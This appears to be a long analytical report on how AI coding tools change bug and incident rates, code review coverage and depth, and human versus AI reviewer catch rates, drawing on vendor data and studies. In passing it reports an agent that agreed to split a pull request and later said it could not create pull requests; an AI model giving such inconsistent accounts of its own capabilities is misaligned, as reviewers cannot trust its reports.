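Faros, a company that sells software for analysing engineering data, reports the largest increases. Its *AI Engineering Report 2026* draws on two years of records from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. For each team, Faros compared the two quarters when the fewest developers used AI with the two when the most did. Bugs per developer rose by 54%, bugs per pull request by 28.7% and monthly incidents by 57.9%. Incidents per pull request more than tripled, rising by 242.7%. All of these problems were counted after whatever review the teams did.

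Developers merged 16.2% more pull requests, with 28.7% more bugs in each. These figures imply about 50% more bugs per developer (1.162 × 1.287 ≈ 1.50), close to the reported rise. The incident figures are inconsistent with each other. If monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and pull requests by 16.2%, and team size did not change, incidents per pull request should have risen by about 36%.

Faros probably calculated the two incident figures from different sets of teams, since it needed data from only six companies to report a metric. Averaging percentages can also produce a gap like this. Suppose one team goes from 1 incident per 100 pull requests to 6, a 500% rise, and another goes from 20 to 18, a 10% fall. The average change is a 245% rise, but if both teams merge 100 pull requests in each period, their combined incidents rise only from 21 to 24.

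Pull requests also became 51.3% larger. If that figure applies to the same teams, bugs per line changed fell by about 15% (1.287 / 1.513 ≈ 0.85). Faros acknowledges that larger pull requests might account for most of the deterioration, and plans to examine this in a later edition.

Faros had no comparison group of teams whose AI use stayed low, so its results include the effects of anything else that changed over the two years, such as better recording of incidents. It also reported only metrics with a statistically significant correlation with AI use, so it would have left out any measure that stayed flat. Its figures are reasonable evidence that bugs and incidents became more frequent at many companies as AI use grew, but weak evidence that the risk of each change tripled. Data from the software company Cortex, which ITPro's *AI is creating more software flaws* identifies as the source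 of a statistic that Loker quotes, show a smaller rise. Pull requests per author rose by 20% in a year and incidents per pull request by 23.5%, which implies about 48% more incidents per author.

DORA's 2024 survey of developers suggested that teams that used more AI had lower throughput and less stable software delivery. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) found that AI use was associated with higher throughput, but still with more instability. DORA's measure of instability combines the change failure rate with the share of unplanned deployments made because of an incident. Respondents who used more AI rated their code quality higher, despite the greater instability.

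DORA's 2025 results do not show how many more deployments failed. According to TechTarget, DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, explained that the survey expressed each effect in standard deviations, which show its direction and relative size. DORA also measured the outcomes differently in 2024, so the change in method could explain some of the shift in throughput between the two years. In a later report on the financial return from AI tools, DORA (2026) assumes that the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6%. This increase is part of a sample calculation, not a measured result, and it leads to $344,000 in extra downtime costs (InfoQ, 2026).

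DORA and Faros disagree about which teams are at risk. Google Cloud (2025), which runs DORA, argues that more changes lead to instability when a company lacks strong automated testing, fast feedback and similar controls. Faros reports the same deterioration in teams that had good practices before they adopted AI. Faros's data has the advantage of coming from records, while DORA relies on what people remember and report. But teams with good practices probably also record their incidents more thoroughly, which could make them look worse in Faros's data. The two companies also have different commercial interests, since Google sells AI coding tools and Faros sells a way to monitor their effects.

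Some measures improved during 2026. CircleCI, which runs automated builds and tests for other companies, examined more than 22 million runs from August. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, in its newsletter Confident Commit (2026), reports that the success rate on the main branch, the shared version of the code, had recovered from a five-year low and that developers were repairing broken main branches sooner. Faros's analysis dates from March 2026 and may describe the worst of the problem, although code can pass every test and still fail in production.

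Averages may also hide large differences between companies. DX, another vendor of engineering data, reports that change failure rates at many organisations now vary by as much as 3 percentage points either side of an industry benchmark of 4%. A company at 7% has seven times the failure rate of one at 1%, so an average of 4% would be a poor guide to the risk at either.

### Failure counts and failure rates

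More changes mean more failures, even if the failure rate stays the same. At a 5% failure rate, a company that goes from 1,000 changes a year to 3,100 goes from 50 failures to 155, or from about one a week to three. To get back to 50, it would have to cut the failure rate to 1.6%. If the rate instead rose to 6%, as in DORA's sample calculation, it would have 186 failures.

InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled with AI, and that the company responded by reviewing its quality controls, including its testing and its ability to roll back changes. If the failure rate had stayed constant, the number of failures would also have more than doubled.

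The failure rate and the number of failures are useful for different decisions. With 3,100 changes, the company gets 2,945 that work, compared with 950 before, and the ratio of failures to working changes is the same. If the new changes are worth as much as the old ones, the extra working changes may justify the extra failures. But the total number of failures affects customers and on-call engineers. With three failures a week, engineers may still be repairing one when the next occurs.

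This arithmetic partly reconciles the steep increases vendors report with the flat revert rate at the company that set out to double its output with AI. If a company merges twice as many changes and reverts the same share of them, it has twice as many reverts. A vendor would report a 100% rise if it counted reverts per developer or per month, but no rise if it counted them per change.

CodeRabbit's figure is already per pull request, so it needs a different explanation. Its tool counts problems before human review, and many of them concern names and formatting, which would rarely lead to a revert. But CodeRabbit also found 75% more logic and correctness problems, so harmless issues can account for only part of the gap.

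Review and testing could account for the rest, but only if they catch a larger share of the faults in AI-written code than in human-written code. Suppose 1% of the issues that CodeRabbit counts would lead to a revert if nobody fixed them. 100 human pull requests would then contain about 6.5 such faults, and 100 AI pull requests about 10.8. If reviewers and tests catch 60% in both groups, 2.6 reverts remain in the human group and 4.3 in the AI group, which is the same ratio as before. To bring the AI group down to 2.6 as well, they would have to catch 76% of its faults.

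That could happen if faults in AI-written code are easier to spot, or if reviewers read it more carefully. A company's AI-written code may also be better than the open-source code that CodeRabbit examined, or its engineers may repair faults with new changes and seldom revert anything. A company can't tell which of these is true from a flat revert rate alone. If its reviewers are catching the extra faults, the rate will rise when they stop catching them.

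## What human and AI reviewers catch

To know how much its reviewers contribute, a company needs their catch rate, the share of the faults present that they point out. A revert rate doesn't measure this. In experiments with planted faults, people have found between half and nearly nine tenths of them, depending partly on how well they knew the code. AI reviewers have found anywhere from none to all. Precision, the share of a reviewer's objections that are correct, also matters, because in one test the models that caught the most faults also rejected the most sound code.

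$$\text{catch rate} = \frac{\text{faults the reviewer flags}}{\text{faults present}} \qquad\qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct objections}}{\text{all objections}}$$

If a change contains ten faults and a reviewer leaves 20 comments, five of which each identify a different fault, the catch rate is 50% and the precision is 25%. A colleague who leaves one correct comment has a precision of 100% but a catch rate of 10%. Precision is easier to measure, because researchers can check the comments one at a time. To measure the catch rate, they need a full list of the faults, including those that nobody noticed, and the simplest way to get one is to plant faults in the code.

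### Review of human-written code

Michael Fagan of IBM reported the best-known early figures in 1976. His inspections were far more formal than reading a pull request. A moderator led a small team, typically including the designer, the programmer and a tester. They prepared in advance, then went through the work together and logged every error. At the insurer Aetna, for example, design and code inspections found 82% of the errors found during development. That figure is probably a little high, because the total leaves out errors that nobody had found yet.

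Most companies now use a much lighter review, in which one or two colleagues read a change at their desks. For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues planted 48 issues in small Java and Python programs and gave the programs to 29 developers to review. Developers who worked without AI help found a median of 50% of the issues. Most of the issues concerned structure or documentation, not wrong results, so this is only a rough guide to how many bugs a reviewer would find.

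Two studies at Microsoft are often cited as evidence that review finds few bugs. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) found that developers and managers saw finding defects as the main reason for review. But only about one in eight of the review comments they classified concerned a defect, and those defects were mostly minor. More often, reviewers suggested improvements to code that already worked. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reports that about 15% of comments point to a possible defect. Tufano and colleagues cite a similar result from Mäntylä and Lassenius: 77% of the issues reviewers raised concerned how easy the code would be to maintain, and 23% concerned what it did.

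These figures describe review comments, not the share of faults that reviewers catch. If 100 changes contain ten faults, and reviewers leave 40 comments, five of which each identify a different fault, then only one comment in eight is about a fault, as at Microsoft, yet the reviewers have caught half of the faults. The title of the 2015 paper therefore goes further than counts of comments can support. The paper's argument that review is slow and often fails to find the functional problems that should block a change is narrower and easier to defend.

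Studies of what happens after release are more favourable to review. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014, extended in 2016) compared components of three open-source projects: Qt, an application toolkit, and VTK and ITK, which process scientific and medical images. They estimated that components with low review coverage had up to two additional defects after release. Components with low participation, where for example reviewers approved changes hastily or without discussion, had up to five. Bavota and Russo (2015) found that unreviewed changes in three large open-source systems were more than twice as likely to introduce a bug as reviewed ones.

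These comparisons are observational, so selection effects could bias them in either direction. Components that get careful review may also have careful programmers and good tests, which would make review look more effective than it is. But teams may also review their riskiest code most closely, which would hide some of the benefit. The larger estimate for participation fits the view that silent approvals add little, but it would also appear if neglected components got both hasty reviews and poor code.

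In *Accelerate*, a book based on DORA's surveys, Forsgren, Humble and Kim (2018) report that teams needing approval from an outside manager or board delivered more slowly but did not have a lower change failure rate. Teams that used peer review, or had no approval process at all, had better delivery performance. An outside board often works from a summary of the change, so the online shop's board would have little chance of noticing that the discount stays on when a customer removes goods. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against outside approval than against review by a colleague who knows the basket code.

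### People looking for faults in AI-written code

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports an experiment with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java method by hand and another with an AI chatbot, and only read the task description for a third. The researchers then introduced faults into all three methods, such as changing a plus to a minus, and asked the participants to find them.

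| Code | Faults found | Average time | Wrong markings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 2.4% |
| Produced with the chatbot | 80% | 2 min 33 s | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 12.7% |

The last row is closest to ordinary review by a colleague. Participants took the longest on this code and still missed a third of the faults, even though it was a single method and they knew there was something to find. A real pull request may cover dozens of files and contain no faults at all, so a reviewer has less reason to keep looking. The comparison isn't quite even, because the unfamiliar code contained five faults and the other pieces four, but participants also took much longer per fault found, a statistically significant difference.

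The experiment is better evidence of how well people know a piece of code than of how well they catch their own errors or an AI tool's, so it doesn't show that authors make the best reviewers. The researchers planted the faults after the participants had finished writing, and participants said they had found 59% of the faults in their hand-written code by remembering the original. Memory doesn't help in the same way with a mistake the author made while writing, because the mistake is part of what the author remembers. The programmer who forgot that customers can remove goods from the basket would reread the discount rule and find it exactly as intended.

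The result is relevant to agents because the person who asks for an agent's code is often the one who approves it. That person probably knows the code better than a stranger would, but less well than if they had written it. The chatbot cut average programming time from about 25 minutes to 14.5, but participants did not spend the saved time on extra checks. In screen recordings, about as many people ran the program and its tests with the chatbot as without it. Ten participants admitted to checking the AI's code only superficially, and one described being done once the tests passed.

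Reviewers also judge fixes that someone else proposes. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to accept or reject a suggested revision, which could be correct or incorrect, to a change under review. The researchers varied the complexity of the code and whether a label attributed the revision to a person or to AI. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect, alone or combined with complexity.

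### Whether knowing that AI wrote the code changes the review

Earlier experiments with labels had mixed results. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of them. In one, 37 students accepted pull requests slightly less often when they were labelled as machine-written, though the supposed author was an automated repair tool from before the current generation of AI. In the other, by Tang and colleagues, 28 participants validated and repaired AI-generated code, and those who knew where the code came from put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that these participants were also unreliable at recognising machine-generated code without help. Reviewers may therefore need a label if they are to read AI code differently.

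Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, using matching questions about human-authored and AI-authored pull requests. About 65% started with less trust in the AI-authored ones. When asked what most often persuades them to approve a human's change, 41% chose tests that cover the risky behaviour and 28.5% chose their own reasoning through the critical cases. For AI-authored changes, 24% chose tests and 55% chose their own reasoning.

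Tests deserve less weight when the agent that wrote the code also wrote them. If an agent writes a discount rule without considering that a basket can shrink, its tests will leave out that case too. Among the 158 respondents who explained why AI-authored changes are harder to approve, 16% mentioned weak or misleading tests and other evidence. Another concern, raised by 40.5%, was that AI-written code misses project context, such as unwritten business rules. About 29% described code that looks right but isn't.

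If they couldn't verify part of a change in the time available, 44% of respondents said they would block an AI-authored change until someone resolved the question, and 19% said they would block a human's. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found a similar pattern in another survey. Even when automated tests passed, reviewers were less willing to accept AI-generated changes without further explanation, across all eight types of change. The drop was largest for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does.

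Both surveys relied on self-reports and asked about human-authored changes first, which encourages respondents to contrast them with AI-authored ones. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* treats its differences as upper bounds on the effect of authorship alone. Actual behaviour may shift in the opposite direction as reviewers get used to agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers and found that as they gained experience, they approved more of the agents' pull requests and put less effort into comments on specific lines.

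Reviewers in at least one large technology company do seem to object more to AI-written code. In a study of 3.52 million changes there, reported by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, AI-generated changes drew 1.92 times as many blocking review threads (objections that the author must resolve before merging) and 1.39 times as many comments. The reviewers may have been stricter, the code may have had more wrong with it, or both. In their label experiment, Singh and colleagues controlled whether the revision was correct, so a label effect could only have come from the reviewers. These results are compatible if reviewers mostly respond to problems they see in AI-written code and the label itself matters little.

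### Authors who can't explain their own changes

A reviewer's question, such as "What happens if someone removes an item from the shopping basket?", may be enough to make the author notice a fault the reviewer hasn't found. This works less well if the author doesn't know how the code handles the basket.

In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues (2026) tested how well programmers understand code they write with AI. The 69 participants were students, researchers and professional developers. Each did one programming task with AI and one without, and had up to 75 minutes per task. OpenAI's o1 model then generated questions about each participant's code, and the researchers removed unclear or trivial ones. With AI, median task completeness rose from 35 to 84 out of 100, but the median share of questions that participants answered correctly fell from 100% to 87.5%.

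The average loss was smaller than the medians suggest. After adjusting for the task, experience and other factors, the researchers estimated that AI use lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 6 percentage points (95% interval 1 to 11). Part of that loss may have occurred because participants who finished more of the task probably had more code to remember. The loss was much larger when participants wrote a set of tests from scratch, the task where AI helped the most. The 12 master's students who worked on it averaged 55% correct answers with AI and 93% without. The size of that gap is uncertain with so few people, but a gap there is worrying because reviewers often rely on the author's tests.

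When an agent submits the change, the reviewer may have no human author to ask. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examines review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Human reviewers were trying to understand the change in 31% of their opening comments on human-written code, but in only 17% of those on agent-written code. The conversations about agent-written code were still about 12% longer, and some of the extra length was wasted. In one, a reviewer asked an agent to move part of a change into a separate pull request. The agent agreed, then later said it could not create pull requests.

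Of Rahman and colleagues' respondents, 29% said unclear ownership was also a reason to stop reviewing AI-authored changes, twice the share for human-authored changes. More said the expertise of the person who had prompted the AI affected their trust (57.5%) than said the same of the AI tool's reputation (32%). A company that wants useful answers to review questions could require whoever submits an agent's change to explain it, though the experiment suggests that some will struggle.

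### AI reviewers tested on planted faults

AI reviewers have a wider range of catch rates than people do. The clearest recent test is in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026), which describes a system in which AI agents write scientific code and another AI model reviews it. The researchers tested the system's checks on 65 changes with a planted defect and 69 sound ones. Automatic checks stopped 18 of the defects, which left 47 for the reviewing model.

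The researchers compared eight models, which each caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 sound changes. The models seldom caught a defect by luck, since they named the actual fault in 295 of their 308 correct rejections. The researchers chose GPT-5.6 Sol, which caught the most defects but also rejected the most sound changes.

About half of the model's rejections in this test were correct (46 of 86). That share would be much lower at a company where faults are rarer. If 50 of 1,000 changes (5%) were faulty, the model would catch 49 of them but also reject about 551 of the 950 sound changes, so only 8% of its rejections would be correct. A model at the low end of the range for catching defects (31 of 47) that rejected no sound code would catch 33 of the 50 faulty changes without wasting developers' time on false rejections.

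The better option depends on what happens after an objection. If another agent can check each objection with little compute, as in a research pipeline, a company might accept hundreds of false alarms to catch 16 more faults. If a developer has to deal with each one, developers would probably start ignoring the tool long before they reached the useful alarms. In practice, the proportion of false alarms would also vary between codebases. A company could reduce it by telling the model to object only to serious problems, but the model would probably then miss some.

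Catch rates also vary with the kind of fault. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small tests in which each Python function contained one planted bug. Some bugs violated only an industry convention that was not evident from the code. For example, an aircraft may need maintenance once it passes a limit on either flying hours or flight cycles, but the faulty code required maintenance only after both limits had been passed. AI reviewers caught from 0% to 100% of these bugs, depending on how obscure the convention was and which model did the review. Each experiment had only five functions, so the percentages mean little on their own, but the examples show why reviewers that do well on textbook bugs may still miss violations of a company's own rules.

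In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, some developers started from a review written by ChatGPT, which had found 42% of the planted issues on average. Their final reviews included a median of 50% of the issues, the same as reviews by developers who worked alone. If the developers and ChatGPT had missed issues independently, together they should have found about 71% (1 − 0.50 × 0.58).

The developers who started from ChatGPT's comments probably fell short because they concentrated on the lines it had already commented on. Across all the reviews, they marked 371 different lines, while those who worked alone marked 484. The ChatGPT group reported more issues in total, but the extra ones were mostly minor, and the group saved no time. Even developers who received a review listing every planted issue saved no time, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.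 Current models would find far more than the 2024 version of ChatGPT did, so the catch rate is out of date, but reviewers may still concentrate on the lines the AI flags. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI review only after the person has finished their own.

Catching a fault also helps only if someone repairs it properly, because a repair can fix one fault and break something that worked. The AI company Imbue built a pipeline in which one agent wrote code, a second reviewed it and a third acted on the comments. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) reports that the reviewing agents flagged legitimate issues, but that the average score on a set of Python tasks did not change significantly.

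### Why adoption is not accuracy

Outside experiments, researchers rarely know which faults a change contained, so they look at what developers did with the review comments. The largest such study, by Zhong and colleagues, covers 278,790 review conversations from 2022 to November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from human reviewers. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier large analysis that found a similar gap. In that analysis, developers addressed 60% of human comments and between 0.9% and 19.2% of comments from AI reviewers.

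AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions, compared with 25,673 from human reviewers. Developers adopted similar numbers from each, about 14,600 from AI and 14,500 from humans, and did not adopt the other 73,000 or so AI suggestions. These counts exclude questions and plain-language comments, through which human reviewers also do much of their work.

The adoption rate also depends on how researchers define it. Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion as adopted if a later edit changed the same line, left it closer to the suggested code than to the original code, and survived into a merged pull request. A correct suggestion therefore counts as unadopted if the programmer fixes the fault in another file or the project later abandons the pull request.

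The researchers examined 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had received a response. In 28.7% of cases, the suggestion was incorrect or would have broken the code. In another 24.0%, the AI had found a real problem, but the developer fixed it differently. Other developers said the change was unnecessary (16.4%), claimed to have fixed the issue already (11.2%) or preferred another style (10.2%).

If those proportions held for all unadopted suggestions, about 24% of all AI suggestions would be wrong (0.834 × 0.287). About 37% would have pointed to something that developers later changed, counting the 16.6% they adopted and the 20% they fixed in another way. That is more than double the adoption rate. These estimates are rough because more than 85% of the conversations that AI reviewers started got no reply. Unanswered suggestions may have been worse than the rest, though some may have been good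 but never read.

Adoption can also overstate accuracy. Developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised, though independent developers rated many of them as minor. Participants in Singh and colleagues' experiment accepted some incorrect revisions. Adopted AI suggestions also tended to make code slightly longer and more complex, while adopted human suggestions made it slightly less complex. Adoption at best measures precision. An AI reviewer that commented only on obvious spelling mistakes could have nearly all its suggestions adopted and still catch no serious faults.

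Merge rates are even harder to interpret. Chowdhury and colleagues compared agent-written pull requests that had received comments but no formal decision. Projects merged 45.2% of the 281 reviewed only by AI tools and 68.4% of the 1,176 reviewed only by people. The researchers then searched the AI comments on 98 rejected or abandoned pull requests for words that suggest a serious problem, such as a crash or a security weakness. In 60% of these pull requests, at most 30% of the AI comments contained such words.

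The paper concludes that noisy comments contribute substantially to pull requests being abandoned, but its data can't establish this. It didn't measure noise on merged pull requests or in human comments, so it is unknown whether the abandoned ones had more. A simpler explanation is that maintainers didn't comment on pull requests they had no interest in merging, which left only the AI tool's comments. Some of the tools also weren't general reviewers, including GitHub's security scanner, which appeared on 36 of the 98 pull requests.

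The merge rate falls when an AI reviewer correctly persuades a project to reject faulty changes, so a low rate is not necessarily a bad sign. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies disagree on whether projects accept agents' pull requests more or less often than people's, although many use the same dataset. The answer depends on which agents and projects each study includes.

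Speed is easier to observe. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* examined 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 projects and found faster decisions when AI agents took part in review, especially when they started it, but no matching improvement in review quality. Chowdhury and colleagues also describe studies of AI review tools inside companies, including a tool that Google deployed widely. Those studies focused on adoption and developers' opinions, which can't show how many more faults would reach customers if an AI reviewer replaced a human one. A company could find out by randomly assigning changes to AI or human reviewers and tracking failures for several months.

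### Mistakes that the author and the reviewer share

A second reviewer helps less if it tends to miss the same faults as the author. Suppose an AI model writes a shop's discount rule and leaves the discount on after the customer removes items, because it assumes that only the basket's highest total counts. If the same model reviews the change, it may well make the same assumption and judge the code correct. Its overall catch rate would then be misleading, because the reviewer needs to catch the faults that this author tends to make.

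Suppose a model's changes contain 100 faults. Sixty are slips, such as using the wrong variable, and 40 break one of the team's rules that the model had no information about. A fresh session of the same model catches 90% of the slips but only 10% of the rule mistakes, or 58 faults in all. A different reviewer catches 70% of each kind, or 70 faults, despite being worse at spotting slips. A third session of the first model might find most of the six slips the second session missed, but it would probably miss most of the other 36 rule mistakes too.

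Self-review can still be worthwhile because a model may notice a slip when it is reading the finished code rather than writing it, much as people do when they reread an email. But passing self-review is weak evidence that the change does what the company wants. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an AI agent reviewed agent-written code, and in 94% of them the agent was reviewing its own work. These 928 were only 0.3% of all the conversations, though the count would miss agents that submit code through a person's account.

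There is less direct evidence on how many mistakes two models share. The closest is *The Specification as Quality Gate*, which tested a panel of four models from three families. Catch rates varied with both the model family and how obscure the rule was, which suggests a reviewer from another family can sometimes find what the first one misses. However, the tests used planted bugs and did not compare how well a model reviews its own mistakes with how well it reviews another model's. A company could measure this by collecting real faults from several models' code and having each model review all of them.

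Having a different AI model review the code won't help much if neither model has access to the shop's rule for how discounts should behave when a basket changes. The reviewer needs that information, for example from a written description or a test written by someone who knows the rule. A human colleague may know it even if nobody has written it down. But a colleague who knows nothing about the shop's discounts could miss the same error as the AI, and would probably read the code more slowly and catch fewer slips.

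## What happens to human review when AI multiplies the changes

Reviewers can only catch faults in changes they read. As AI tools multiply the changes, a team may review a smaller share of them, which lowers review coverage, or review each one less closely, which lowers review depth. Either can fall without the other. If the online shop's reviewers read half of the changes line by line and skip the rest, coverage is 50%. If they approve every change without opening the files, coverage is 100% even though they catch no faults.

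The most detailed evidence comes from a software company where the number of changes tripled as its developers adopted AI. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%.

### Why waits grow faster than the workload

Suppose the shop's reviewers can get through 10 changes a day and programmers submit 7. Changes still have to wait sometimes, because they arrive in bunches and reviewers can't save up the free time from a quiet morning. If changes arrive at random and review times also vary at random, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time from submission to the end of review:

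$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

Here $\mu$ is the number of reviews the team can do in a day and $\lambda$ is the number of changes that arrive in a day. With 7 arrivals a day, $W$ is 1/(10 − 7), or a third of a day. If AI tools raise arrivals to 9.5 a day, $W$ becomes 1/(10 − 9.5), or two days. The number of changes has grown by 36%, but each one takes six times as long to get through review, even though the reviewers can still keep up. At 12 arrivals a day they can't keep up, and the backlog grows by about two changes every day.

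Larger changes have the same effect, because they lower $\mu$. If programmers still submit 7 changes a day but each takes a third longer to read, the team can do only 7.5 reviews a day, and the average time is again two days.

*What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that at Meta, the number of diffs per developer rose by 51% in a year, and that the lines of code per human-landed diff rose by 106%. Each developer therefore seems to produce about three times as many lines for someone to read (1.51 × 2.06 ≈ 3.1). The share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours is falling, and reviewers in some large groups have thousands of diffs waiting.

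Some open-source projects also have a growing backlog. Apache DataFusion, a database query engine, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) explains that the project used to treat a pull request as evidence of commitment that deserved a review in return. That worked when writing a pull request took real effort, but a short prompt to a coding agent can now produce one in much less time than it takes to review. One account opened 12 in under three hours. Lamb found it impossible to keep giving every author a full review, and the project changed its process to match reviewers' effort more closely to authors'.

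The formula assumes that reviewers work at the same pace however long the queue gets, but in practice they may speed up. If the shop's reviewers spend a fifth less time on each change, they can do 12.5 a day, and the average time drops back to a third of a day with 9.5 arrivals. Letting 2.5 of the 9.5 changes through without review would have the same effect. So a short queue may mean that a team has enough reviewers, or that it is reviewing less thoroughly or skipping some changes.

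### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software set its engineers a goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for commercial AI coding tools and did not limit how much its developers used them. The chief technology officer and colleagues analysed the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

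The researchers could not isolate the effect of the goal because it applied to everyone from the same day. But developers had started using AI in different months, so the researchers used a staggered difference-in-differences design. It compares the change in each developer's monthly pull requests after they started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

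Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. This raw 2.09-fold increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company over the year. A model that follows the same developers over time, with a single allowance for any company-wide shift after the goal, estimates a 1.72-fold increase. The preferred model, which makes a separate allowance for every calendar month, estimates a 1.46-fold increase.

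A simplified example shows why the last figure is so much lower. Suppose a developer starts using AI and goes from 20 pull requests a month to 40, while colleagues whose AI use hasn't changed go from 20 to 27. The developer's output doubles, but the colleagues' growth suggests it would have risen 1.35-fold anyway, which leaves a gain of about 1.48-fold (2 ÷ 1.35) from AI.

The 1.46-fold estimate could be too low if AI caused some of the company-wide growth, for example if a better model raised many developers' output in the same month. It could be too high if developers started using AI when they also decided to work harder. The estimated average gain over all the months after adoption is 42% with the simpler model, but 14% and 18% with two methods that compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted. Neither of the lower estimates is statistically significant at the 5% level.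 It is fairly clear that AI raised throughput, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

The size of the increase mattered more to reviewers than its cause, because they had more changes to read and each one was typically longer. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into tiny pieces.

### Coverage and depth at the same company

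By April 2026, the company had more active developers and each opened more pull requests, so the total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, which left about twice as many pull requests per reviewer.

The percentages that He and colleagues report make it look as if people were doing less reviewing. Applying them to the higher volume gives a different picture. For every 100 changes before the goal, there were about 310 in April 2026:

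| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Written comment from a person | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| All changes | 100 | 310 |

People commented on about two thirds more changes than before, but silent approvals nearly tripled, and the number of changes that no person reviewed rose ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled.

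The share of changes that received comments fell from 39% to 21%. About half of this fall came from reviewers covering a smaller share of all changes, and the other half came from their commenting on a smaller share of the changes they did review. Before the goal, reviewers commented on 44% of the changes they reviewed (39 out of 89). At that rate, about 30% of all changes would still have received a comment when coverage fell to 68%.

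That second half is harder to interpret, because a reviewer who approves without commenting may have read the change for half an hour or not at all. AI reviewers could also have reduced the number of human comments without anyone reading less. If an AI reviewer has already pointed out that the discount code lacks a test, a colleague who noticed the same thing has no reason to repeat it.

The share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. By the end of the period, 68% had a human review, so at least 52% must have had both. AI review therefore added to human review on many changes but replaced it on others. Late in the period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

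He et al. compared pull requests labelled as AI-authored with unlabelled ones by the same author in the same month and, after adjusting for size, found no difference in the chance of a human review. The company applied the label to pull requests it attributed to AI. The label covered almost no pull requests at the start of the study period and about 90% by the end.

The labelled changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge. They also waited about 15% longer for that first review and drew about 9% more human comments. They did not go through more rounds of revision, so extra rework by authors probably didn't cause the delay. Reviewers may have needed longer to understand the code, or developers may have used AI for more complicated changes, a difference that the adjustment for size would only partly capture.

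Across the company, the slowest tenth of merged changes took at least about 66 hours from first commit to merge at the peak in 2025, and this figure fell in early 2026. Among changes that received a written human comment, the equivalent figure rose from about 63 hours before the surge to a peak of about 114, and was still about 73 in 2026. The overall figure fell because a smaller share of changes received this kind of substantive review.

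This is similar to the shop letting 2.5 of its 9.5 daily changes bypass the queue. A manager who looked only at the company's overall lead time in 2026 could have concluded that reviewers had caught up.

### What a flat revert rate leaves out

The reduction in human review did not visibly increase reverts, which made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. Their share also did not rise among developers who had started using AI.

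He and colleagues also checked whether authors soon had to repair their AI-authored changes. Within a week of merging one, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same codebase than after merging another kind of change. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, and the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. People who merged AI-authored changes seem to have done more work afterwards in general, without being especially likely to make repairs.

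A sudden collapse in quality would probably have shown up in these measures, but many ordinary faults would not. Suppose someone merges the discount rule that still takes 10% off after a customer removes goods from the basket. The finance team notices three weeks later, and a different engineer corrects the rule with a new change. The correction isn't a revert, and it doesn't count as a follow-up fix because the researchers looked only for fixes by the original author within 14 days.

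The study has no data on production incidents, defects reported by customers or how easy the code is to maintain. Its estimate for bug fixes gives some reason for caution. At the level of AI use in April 2026, developers opened an estimated 2.6 times as many bug fixes as they would have without AI, but only 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. Part of the difference may be because AI tools write clearer titles, which make bug fixes easier to recognise in the data. The researchers did not have data from the company's issue tracker, so they could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

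The flat revert rate also doesn't show that the missing human reviews would have been useless. AI review became far more common over the same period, and the models that wrote the code improved. Both developments might have reduced faults while the drop in human review let more through. Reviewers may also have skipped mainly the changes that looked safe.

### Agents' pull requests in public projects

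Public projects let researchers compare how people treat AI-written and human-written changes from the same period. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity. About 61% of the pull requests had no recorded review.

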